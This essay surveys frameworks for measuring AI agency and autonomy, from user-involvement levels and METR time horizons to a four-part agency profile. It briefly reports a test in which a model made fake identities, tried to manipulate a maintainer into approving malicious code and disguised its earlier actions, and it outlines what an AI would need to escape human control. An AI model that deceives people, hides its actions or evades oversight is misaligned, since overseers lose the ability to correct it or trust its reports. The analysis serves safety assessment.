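# Measuring the autonomy of AI systems: causal, epistemic, normative and generative agency

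## Agency, autonomy and the limits of a single scale

The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which it acts without direction or approval. AI companies now sell systems that shop online, repair software and compile research reports with little supervision. People who build, buy or regulate such systems often want to know how autonomous a particular one is. A common approach is to place every system on a single scale, from passive tools to fully independent systems.

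Autonomy is closely related to agency, the capacity to act toward goals, and agency has several components that need not increase together. Causal agency is how far a system's choices change the world, and whether it considers those effects when choosing. Epistemic agency is how far it seeks evidence, forms beliefs and revises them without instruction. Normative agency is how far it interprets, ranks, keeps or rejects the goals and rules it acts on. Generative agency is how far it originates goals, plans, tools or further systems that nobody asked for. An agency profile reports a separate result for each component. An assessor who reports a single level or score instead has to decide, openly or not, what it stands for.

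### Agents, scaffolds and capability

The word "agent" has no settled meaning in AI research. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf. Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) directs its own processes and tool use. A program that follows a fixed script could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

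Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook uses an older definition, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition includes some very simple machines. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept this because they treat agency as a matter of degree: a motion-sensitive light switch has almost none, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room has a little more. Saying that a system has agency in this sense implies nothing about whether it is conscious.

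A language model by itself only returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, the scaffold may pass the model's output to a web browser or run it as code, then return the result so the model can take another step. Capability is how well the resulting system performs a task, regardless of who started the task.

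*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al.) distinguishes agency from autonomy by comparing two agents. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do little, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised. A second agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Agency in this example is mostly causal agency, the reach of the tools. Capability also varies separately, since developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on simple work.

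### Two invented systems

Two imaginary systems illustrate the difficulty. The first is a coding agent that acts only when someone gives it a task. It can then edit files, run code and publish changes to software that people are using, and it stops when the task is finished.

The second is a companion chatbot, which can do nothing except send messages to one person. It remembers past conversations and starts new ones unprompted. It also sticks to preferences it has stated. For example, if it has said that it will not discuss a subject, it keeps declining when the person presses it.

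The coding agent has far more causal agency, even after counting what people may do in response to the chatbot's writing. The chatbot has more generative agency, because it starts things, and on this description more normative agency, because it keeps to a preference under pressure. Both could run on the same language model, with all the differences coming from the scaffold and the instructions.

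### Five levels of user involvement

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. The user is the person or AI agent that issues the initial request. They describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the role that remains for the user. They illustrate the levels with one request for a research report, given to one agent whose model, tools and environment stay the same throughout.

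| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search queries, summaries and code while the user plans and does the work | Keeps full control of the workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works in parallel on the parts the user delegates | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, asking for preferences and expert knowledge | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, perhaps with no means of taking over |
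| 4 | Approver | Carries out the work and contacts the user only about obstacles or consequential actions | Approves, rejects or supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything itself and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is the subtlest. A level 3 agent may ask the user what the report should look like before writing up its findings, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. A developer can move the same agent up or down the levels by changing when it must stop and ask, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision.

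The coding agent fits this scheme fairly well. It belongs at level 5 if it goes from task to published change without asking anyone, and at level 4 if a person must approve publication. The companion chatbot fits badly. Nobody approves its messages or sets its course, which suggests level 5, but it communicates constantly with its user, which is the mark of level 2. More fundamentally, the framework starts from a user's request, and many of the chatbot's conversations begin without one, so strictly speaking nobody occupies the role that the levels describe.

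If an assessor assigns level 5 to both the coding agent and the chatbot, the scale doesn't show that the coding agent can take down a company's website while the chatbot cannot open a file. If the assessor assigns level 2 to the chatbot instead, the coding agent ranks as more autonomous, even though it has never initiated anything. Redefining the levels would not help, because each system exceeds the other in some component of agency, and any single ordering must either rank one above the other or declare a tie.

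Feng and colleagues wanted to help developers decide how much to involve users, and they deliberately set capability and environment aside, so it would be unfair to hold this against them. It is a mistake, though, to read the level as a summary of the whole system.

Their proposal for measuring the level raises a difficulty on its own terms. In their "assisted evaluation", a standby user helps the agent only as much as it needs. The assessor picks a success threshold T and first runs the agent alone. If the agent reaches T on all the main tasks, it is level 5. Otherwise, the user gives the approvals and rejections typical of level 4, then the feedback typical of level 3, and so on until the agent reaches T. The kind of help it needed to get there determines its level.

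The procedure finds the least help a system needs to succeed. This depends on the system's capability and is a different quantity from the involvement that its developers designed in. An agent built to run unattended that fails half its tasks would be rated below level 5, and a lower T could raise its rating without any change to the agent.

### The time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed a second way to give a system a single value. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing a system by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, most often 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work.

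METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page on which the organisation publishes new values, sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, falling back on estimates for some tasks where it has no reliable times. It then joins a model to a scaffold, runs the combination six times on every task, and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve along which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the 50% time horizon and *β* the steepness of the fall, one can write the curve as

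$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When a task's length *t* equals the system's horizon *h*, the probability of success is one half, whatever the steepness *β*. With an illustrative *β* of 1, a system with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, places the method within item-response theory, a family of models that examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The method uses human working time as its guide to difficulty.

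Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3, and estimated that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates for individual models are much less certain than this trend. A METR (2026) note on the method's limits, written by one of the original paper's main authors, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A correction METR made in March 2026 also affected its measurements.

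The time horizon measures capability, as defined above, rather than autonomy. METR sets every task and every system then works on it alone, so the test conditions fix the degree of independence in advance, and the systems differ in how difficult a task they can complete. METR itself answers "No" when asked whether the horizon is the length of time that an agent can act autonomously. The hours refer to how long the tasks take humans, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. People still often take the horizon for a measure of autonomy, and the blurb for Commonplace's *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter*, an interview with METR's president, describes it in those words.

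The two invented systems illustrate this. The coding agent might score a horizon of many hours. Its score would be the same if it also tended to start its own projects between tasks, because the test gives it no opportunity to do so. The companion chatbot would fail almost every task because it has no tools, and the result would not reflect its memory, initiative or persistence.

The choice of tasks further limits what the horizon measures. METR draws the tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and makes them self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* builds on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, no task involves other autonomous agents, and automatic scoring reduces the need for value judgments. The tasks are still relevant evidence for METR's main claim, which concerns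 the trend on software and research tasks over several years, so Witkin goes too far when he finds it hard to say what of substance the benchmark shows. But he is right to object to reading a horizon as a general fact about a system. METR's January note reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when it applied the same method to visual computer use.

Figures from real work support this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by October the company's agents had an estimated success rate of 46% when working alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the software that runs finished models.

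METR has since widened its suite. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not support reliable measurements above 16 hours, and in November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker on tasks that require judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The wider suite gives a fuller picture of capability, but it still consists of tasks that METR assigns.

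### What kind of number an assessor has

Statisticians distinguish scales by what one can do with their values. An ordinal scale gives an order but no distances, just as finishing places in a race do not show whether the winner led by a second or a minute. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal amounts, but zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as weight in kilograms, also has a true zero, so a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one.

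The five levels of user involvement form an ordinal scale. Nobody has shown that the step from operator to collaborator equals the step from approver to observer, so a consultant cannot be treated as the average of an operator and an observer. Time horizons are easier to misread, because minutes do form a ratio scale. Two hours of human work is twice one hour, but a system with a two-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, and METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, so a measure may show which of two models is better but not by how much.

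Whether a value can be trusted also depends on the reliability and validity of the measurement. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements, by the same or another assessor, give the same result. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight each time someone steps off and on again. Validity is how well a measure captures what it is named after, so even a reliable bathroom scale is a poor measure of fitness. The companion chatbot's autonomy level has a reliability problem because one careful assessor could choose level 2 and another level 5. A time horizon labeled "autonomy" has a validity problem that more tasks or tighter error bars would not fix.

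### Why the components matter for catastrophic risk

In discussions of catastrophic risk, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Much of the work on measuring autonomy is done with this danger in mind. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), for example, lists among its aims better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

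To escape control, an AI system would need enough of all four kinds of agency. It would need normative agency to act on goals its developers did not intend and keep them when people try to correct it, and generative agency to start pursuing those goals unasked. It would also need enough epistemic agency to understand its situation and get around its overseers, and enough causal agency for its actions to have serious effects. Neither the coding agent nor the companion chatbot meets all these conditions. The coding agent has the means but, as described, no projects of its own, while the chatbot has initiative and persistence but almost no means. Chai and Railton observe that for now people specify most of the goals of AI agents, which are free mainly to choose sub-goals and plans. Any change in this will appear first in particular components of agency.

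Agents at different autonomy levels can carry similar risks, and an agent can become riskier without changing level. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that earns money on its own and a level 4 agent that fails to do so without help. A safety test that measures only unaided success would rate the level 4 agent as safer, but the two carry similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only a single click of approval from its user. If the developers of the coding agent, which is already at level 5, give it a lasting memory and let it open tasks for itself, it stays at level 5 and its time horizon need not change, but it can now publish changes nobody requested to live software.

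## Choosing the components to measure

An agency profile needs a list of components, but researchers disagree about what belongs on it. Published lists range from three to ten entries, and "autonomy" can mean different things on different lists. Researchers also made their lists for different purposes, such as comparing machines with animals or deciding how closely people should supervise a product.

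### Components taken from theories and definitions

Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that no single philosophical account of agency fills every role people expect the concept to fill. He draws on several accounts to describe five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

A system is goal-directed in Dung's minimal sense if it seeks out certain states in many situations and maintains them against disturbance, so that crediting it with a goal helps people predict its behaviour. A chess program qualifies because supposing that it wants to capture the queen helps people predict some of its moves, whereas a pocket calculator does not qualify. A more strongly goal-directed system predicts the outcome of each action, estimates how valuable that outcome would be, and picks the action with the highest expected value. Dung contrasts this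 with habit, in which a system has learned that an action is valuable but does not represent its outcome.

Autonomy in its minimal form is the ability to become active unprompted. Animals have this ability, but ChatGPT lacks it because it waits for a prompt. A system is more autonomous if it relies more on learning than on what its designer built in, and if it can develop goals that the designer did not intend. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without an intermediary. A system has no efficacy if a person must act on its output, a low degree if it acts while a person supervises and corrects it, and a high degree if it acts successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring.

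Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. It requires a system to have learned that some outcomes are useful only as steps toward others. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung attributes intentionality to a system if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing or revising them as a result. He leaves open whether something simpler would suffice.

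Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as a precondition for the other four dimensions. A robot that moves at random can move and knock things over without help, but it has no purpose in doing so and is not an agent. Once a system meets this condition, it could in principle score high on any of the four and low on the rest. Dung can still say that system A has more agency than system B if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, neither the coding agent nor the companion chatbot has more agency than the other.

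The rule is harder to satisfy with a longer list. If the components varied independently and ties never occurred, the probability that one of two randomly chosen systems exceeded the other on all *n* components would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

That is one in eight for four components, one in 16 for five and one in 128 for eight. Real components often rise together, so overall rankings are more common than this, but a long list of components will still leave many pairs of systems unranked.

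Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, wanted components that would help people match rules and supervision to particular systems. They compared seven definitions of agents from computer science and chose autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, although they acknowledge that not every definition mentions generality. Each component has six levels. For autonomy, they adapted the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. In these levels, the "principal" is the person or group directing the system.

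| Level of autonomy | What the system does | What remains for the principal |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as the principal dictates | Everything |
| A.1, restricted | Performs a single automated task | Direct oversight of all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | Performs a range of automated tasks | Staying engaged and ready to take control |
| A.3, intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Input on critical decisions |
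| A.4, high | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Oversight when those circumstances do not hold |
| A.5, full | Performs all tasks | Nothing |

Unlike Feng and colleagues' levels of user involvement, these levels rise partly with the number of tasks that a system can handle.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy level combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. They distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which people carry out what the system suggests. A system with comprehensive control of a simulation gets level E.3, and so does one with only a minor effect on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rightly describe these values as heuristics, since the two systems could do very different kinds of harm.

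Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal to balancing many sub-goals. At the top level, a system can also generate its own goals and interpret vague ones. Generality ranges from a single task to every human cognitive task. The paper applies all four scales to the Go-playing system AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, and two language models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
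|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung's rule ranks only three of the six possible pairs of systems. Claude ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The rule doesn't rank the Waymo car against Claude overall, because the car is more autonomous and effective but less general.

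The table also shows a disagreement with Dung, who says that a language model without added software lacks autonomy and efficacy altogether. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the chat-only ChatGPT level 2 for both. They don't disagree about how ChatGPT works, but they apply different criteria. Dung gives no credit for autonomy to a system that waits for a prompt, and none for efficacy to one that only supplies text for people to act on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT credit for composing its answers without help and for influencing readers. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about a system and use the same word for a component, but still report different results.

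### Agency as a response to consequences

Other researchers start from the idea that an agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, illustrate this with Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes his grass green. If someone replaced his lawn with a grass that needs less water and Jones then watered it less, he would have adapted to a change in the effects of watering. An assessor can run the same experiment on an AI system by changing what an action does and observing whether the system still chooses it.

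MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions of agency:

- degrees of freedom, or the range of options a system can choose from
- influence, or how much its choices affect
- the speed of its adaptation
- the effectiveness of its adaptation
- robustness, which depends on the changes in its environment it can adapt to
- retargetability, which depends on the changes of goal it can adapt to
- coherence, or how similar its goal stays from one decision to the next
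- self-preservation

They suggest adding to the list a system's separation from its environment and how much of that environment it perceives. They consider AlphaGo more coherent than a human but with far fewer degrees of freedom. They leave open whether a smaller set of independent dimensions underlies the list.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, reduce a similar idea to three conditions. A system must generate actions directed at an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat fails because its behaviour is fixed. For each condition, the authors describe a hierarchy:

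| Condition | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating actions | Reacts to the latest observation | Uses a summary of the current state | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs |
| Modelling outcomes | Knows what tends to go with what | Knows what its interventions would change | Can imagine what would have happened otherwise |
| Adapting | Adjusts to the context | Updates its learned behaviour | Reconsiders how it learns or changes strategy |

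Miehling and colleagues put a self-driving car and a robotic gripper at the middle level for both actions and outcomes. The car reaches only the lowest level of adaptation, by adjusting to driving conditions, while the gripper reaches the middle level by updating its grasping policy after successes and failures. They place a language model by itself at the middle level for actions and the lowest for outcomes and adaptation. They argue more broadly that several such models, working together and with people, can have more agency as a group than any of them has alone.

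They call this functional agency, and they limit it to autonomy in *means*, the choice of how to reach a specified goal. They leave out autonomy in *ends*, a stronger condition that includes generating one's own goals. A system could therefore reach the top of all three hierarchies without ever initiating anything, and the companion chatbot would get the same result if it never opened a conversation.

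Engineers can also divide agency into four functions, which are holding a goal, understanding the situation, making a plan and carrying it out. Different parts of a system, or different people, may perform these functions. For example, a driver with a navigation app chooses the destination and steers, while the app plans the route. This division helps identify which part or person has an ability, but measuring degrees of agency also requires a scale for each function.

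### Graded lists built from earlier research

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) built the typology in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* from twelve recent overviews of AI agents. They extracted 21 characteristics and condensed them into ten dimensions, then removed overlaps. For example, they moved self-evaluation into reasoning because they could not isolate it as a separate characteristic. The final version has eight dimensions: knowledge scope, perception, reasoning, interactivity, operation, contextualization (the use of context and memory), self-improvement and normative alignment. The levels run from 0 (non-agentic) to 3 (speculative, resembling human general intelligence). In the operation dimension, a system at level 0 acts only when someone invokes it, at level 1 it works in sessions, at level 2 it runs continuously, and at level 3 it decides for itself when to act and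 what to do.

To test the typology, the researchers had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research agent, collect 43 systems, classify them and suggest improvements. This exercise led them to add normative alignment to the list of components. The agent then repeated the exercise three times while reviewing its earlier output, and the typology changed little. The researchers checked the agent's work for errors, but this stability is weak evidence of reliability because the agent was reviewing its own classifications, not assessing the systems independently.

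Wissuchek and Zschech also offer a simplified version, which adds up four dimensions as "cognitive agency" and the other four as "environmental agency" and treats six points as high. Microsoft's Copilot Agents get five cognitive points and six environmental points, which makes them "task agents". One more cognitive point would make them "complex agents", the same type as OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator. Wissuchek and Zschech had to estimate some levels from experience because developers had not published enough information, so a small difference in judgment could change a system's type.

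Lassiter and Bent organise existing tests and metrics under five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is consistency in memory, context and intent. An assessor can look for evidence under these dimensions, but many of the tests measure capability. In the Tool Dexterity Index, listed under environmental interaction, an agent gains 1 point for using a tool optimally, loses half a point for ignoring a better one and loses a full point for misuse. Its score is the total divided by the number of opportunities to use tools. An agent whose only tool reformats text could get a perfect score even though it can change almost nothing.

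*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of conversations with humanlike chatbots, divides agency into intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation. Intention is forming or stating goals, plans or stances, and execution is carrying them out with observable effects. Separating the two lets researchers record that one party proposed a direction and the other carried it out. A single score for goal-directed behaviour would hide that difference.

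### Kinds of agency instead of degrees

AI systems can also be classified by what kind of agent they are, regardless of how much agency they have. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) presents this as a separate question from the one that Dung or Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address, and classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Moral agency depends on intentions, while legal agency is the ability to create, alter or end rights and duties through one's actions.

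These three distinctions produce eight combinations. Fourie regards three as conventional, including the collective, non-human legal agency of a corporation, and three as contested, such as the moral agency of a nation. The remaining two, individual non-human legal agency and individual non-human moral agency, are controversial and matter most for AI. Fourie doubts that any AI system meets the demanding conditions for moral agency, but wants people to consider legal agency separately because it may be hard to attribute an AI system's actions to a particular person.

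Fourie's typology does not distinguish between the coding agent and the companion chatbot, because both would be candidates for these two controversial combinations. Changing the degree of a system's agency would not settle which kind of agency it has either. Giving the coding agent more permissions would let it do more but would not make it liable for anything, and a legislature could make it liable without changing its software. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) similarly divides AI agency into computational, social and legal dimensions. An assessor who wants to know who is responsible for a system's actions will need this kind of analysis as well as an agency profile.

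### The four components and their boundaries

None of these proposals divides agency into causal, epistemic, normative and generative components. This division is a working classification with no established source, so assessors have to write down what each component includes before they score anything.

Causal agency combines a system's reach with its sensitivity to consequences. The coding agent has considerable reach, and it shows sensitivity to consequences if it holds back an update that would take a website offline.

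An AI research assistant shows epistemic agency when it checks a second source without being told to because the first looks doubtful. The ability to state many facts isn't enough to show epistemic agency, since a model may have absorbed them in training and never check them.

Normative agency covers goals and rules from any source, whether a developer, a user or the system itself. For example, a system exercises it when it decides which of two conflicting rules takes priority. Generative agency includes setting a new goal and building a tool that nobody requested.

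Normative and generative agency both involve goals, so they need a clear boundary. Generative agency covers starting a goal, and normative agency covers keeping, ranking or rejecting one. If the companion chatbot decides, unasked, to teach its user Spanish, that is evidence of generative agency. Continuing the lessons after the user tells it to stop is evidence of normative agency.

Similar rules help with other borderline cases. If an agent gives up on editing a file because it discovers that the file doesn't exist, it has revised a belief, which is epistemic agency. If it gives up because it considers the edit harmful, it has rejected a goal, which is normative agency. Looking for evidence that bears on the current task is epistemic even if nobody requested the search, whereas starting an inquiry into an unrelated subject is generative.

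Sub-goals are harder to classify. When a coding agent writes a test to help fix a bug, it is pursuing a goal someone else set in a way that person would expect, so the choice is part of its capability. A sub-goal counts as generative when it goes beyond anything the assignment covers, and an assessor must know the assignment to judge this.

Fourie describes a case that an assessor might have to divide up this way. The UK's AI Security Institute reported it after testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5. While pursuing its assigned goal in a cybersecurity test, the model created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Inventing the identities is evidence of generative agency if nothing in the assignment covered it. If the model had instructions not to deceive people, disregarding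 them is evidence of normative agency. To assess causal agency, the assessor would consider what the code could have changed if the maintainer had approved it.

Other papers use these names differently, which can mislead someone searching the literature. *Extended Creativity* (2025) describes a framework by Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer in which "causal agency" means any behaviour that exerts influence or has effects, whether or not the agent considers those effects when choosing what to do. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses "epistemic agency" for what human users exercise when they actively construct and evaluate reasoning with an AI system's help. A system with high epistemic agency could reduce its user's epistemic agency. One of the definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected describes "generative agents" as programs that simulate believable human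 behaviour.

### How the published components map onto the four

Few published components correspond to exactly one of the four kinds of agency. The last column of the table below lists those that match none of them well.

| Proposal | Causal | Epistemic | Normative | Generative | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung | Efficacy; choosing by expected outcomes | Holding beliefs; learning | Reflecting on reasons | Becoming active unprompted | Planning |
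| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Efficacy | None | Interpreting vague goals | Generating its own goals | Autonomy; generality; the rest of goal complexity |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Degrees of freedom; influence; most of adaptation | Perception | Coherence | None | Retargetability; self-preservation; separation |
| Miehling and colleagues | Modelling outcomes; adapting | Using flexible knowledge and beliefs | None | None | The rest of generating actions |
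| Wissuchek and Zschech | Interactivity | Knowledge scope; part of self-improvement | Part of normative alignment | Highest level of operation | Reasoning; perception; contextualization |
| Lassiter and Bent | Environmental interaction | Learning and adaptation | Consistency of intent | Forming objectives | Autonomy; achieving objectives; consistency of memory |

Generality fits badly as a component because it describes how widely a result for any of the other components holds. In measuring epistemic agency, for example, an assessor may find that a system revises its beliefs readily in chemistry but hardly at all in law. The assessor can deal with this by stating, next to each result, the kinds of work it is based on.

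Planning contributes to all four components, since a system can plan to gather evidence, defend a rule or pursue a goal it has set itself. Planning an assigned task is part of capability, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the human tasks that a system can complete, as METR's time horizon does. But a profile that leaves out planning can miss important differences between systems. A system that pursues its own goal for an afternoon and one that does so for a year may both show generative agency, but the second could have much more serious consequences. A measure of capability should therefore accompany the results for the four components.

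Autonomy, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it, depends partly on supervision, which an employer can change without changing the system. An assessor should record conditions like supervision alongside the profile.

Normative alignment differs from normative agency, though the two are easy to confuse. In Wissuchek and Zschech's typology, the levels of normative alignment rise from following rules to understanding social norms to reasoning from human values. A system that firmly rejected its developers' rules in favour of its own would get a low alignment level while showing considerable normative agency. An assessor who copied the alignment level into an agency profile would therefore underrate the agency of a system that might need the closest monitoring.

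### Testing a split

The components of a useful split can vary separately. Dung argues that a system could be high on one dimension and low on another, but this shows only that separate variation is conceivable. He expects greater planning ability, for example, to correlate strongly with general intelligence. Assessors can seek stronger evidence by changing one feature of a system at a time. Withdrawing the coding agent's permission to publish should reduce its causal agency, and letting it open its own tasks should increase its generative agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causal responsibility to AI, similarly uses scenarios that raise autonomy while leaving efficacy, generality and goal complexity unchanged.

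Two components can be correlated without being the same. Taller people tend to weigh more, for example, and doctors still measure both height and weight. But if every change that increases epistemic agency also increases generative agency by a similar amount, an assessor gains little by reporting them separately.

Each component also needs its own evidence. Dung suggests observing autonomy and efficacy in a system's behaviour, and inferring planning from its algorithm, its training or its pursuit of long-term goals. For stronger goal-directedness, he points to outcome devaluation experiments. In a typical version, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food and then makes the food unattractive. If the rat then presses less, it is responding to the value of the outcome rather than acting from habit.

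Finally, no fact should count twice. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, a system that handles more tasks can rise in both autonomy and generality. They also associate setting one's own objectives with both high generality and the top level of goal complexity. Four of MacDermott and colleagues' eight dimensions concern aspects of adaptation, so averaging all eight would give adaptation half the weight.

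The four-part split is weakest where one component depends on another. A system cannot choose actions for their effects without beliefs about those effects, so poor epistemic agency could look like poor causal agency. An assessor can separate the two by telling the system exactly what each action will do, then changing those effects to see whether its choice changes. Normative agency is similarly hard to measure, because a system that sets no goals of its own gives the assessor fewer chances to see whether it keeps to its goals. The assessor can instead assign it a goal and then give it reasons to abandon that goal.

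## Deciding what counts as the system being assessed

An assessor who has chosen which components of agency to measure still has to decide which system to test. "The coding agent" could mean a language model, the same model with its scaffold, the product a company has installed, or several agents working together. It might also include the engineer who approves the changes. Each choice can give a different agency profile, so the assessor has to define the system before running any tests.

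### Model, scaffold, product or group

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model works under, and together with the tools it roughly makes up the scaffold. Suppose an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model can read a receipt, but it needs a connection to the expense software to file one. The harness might require the model to flag anything over a hundred dollars. The environment determines which files and systems the agent can reach, so the data and the stakes differ between a company laptop and a personal phone, even for the same agent.

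An assessor can test the model alone, the model with a scaffold, or the finished product in the environment where people use it. The system being assessed can also be a group of agents, since some agents hand parts of their work to "subagents". Testing each subagent separately could miss what they can do together. For example, if one subagent can read customer records and another can publish, together they could publish the records, though neither could alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that whoever runs the software coordinating such a group should maintain oversight of the whole chain. An assessor who wants to know what the group can do should test the whole chain too.

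### Tools, approvals and time

A list of tools describes only part of what a system can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) defines agency by what a system can perceive as well as what it can affect, because a lack of information can constrain an agent as much as a lack of tools. The assessor should therefore list the data the system can read and the permission attached to each tool. In some of Anthropic's products, for example, a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Memory also affects what a system can do, so if the assessor erases it before every test, the results can't show whether the system keeps to a preference from one week to the next.

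The phrase "human in the loop" covers many forms of oversight without distinguishing between them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people at different positions in the process see different information and face different delays and workloads. One engineer might read each of the coding agent's changes before publication, another might watch a live log, and a third might review the week's changes on Friday, too late to stop a harmful one from reaching users.

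Users also change a system's autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats as a decision for developers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks them to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had probably switched from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary, so an assessor who recorded only the approvals might wrongly conclude that they had stopped supervising.

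The same study shows how hard it is to establish from outside which approvals apply. Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. When staff checked a sample by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's customers may also review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic cannot see. An assessor who has only the logs should ask the organisation running the agent who approves what.

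The length of the assessment also affects the results. The companion chatbot could easily go an hour without starting a conversation, and an assessor who watched it for only that long would find no generative agency. Results can also go out of date. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns went from lasting at least about 25 minutes to at least 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that changes in users, their tasks and the product also contributed.

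### Three boundaries for the coding agent

The table below describes the coding agent within three boundaries, with the same language model in each. In the second column of results, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains a copy of the company's software.

| Component | Model alone | Model with scaffold in a sandbox | Product installed at a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Affects the world only through people who use its text | Can change the copy and respond to the effects | Can change live software and take a website offline |
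| Epistemic | Can revise a claim when someone supplies evidence | Can also run tests and search files for evidence | Can also consult live error reports, if it has access |
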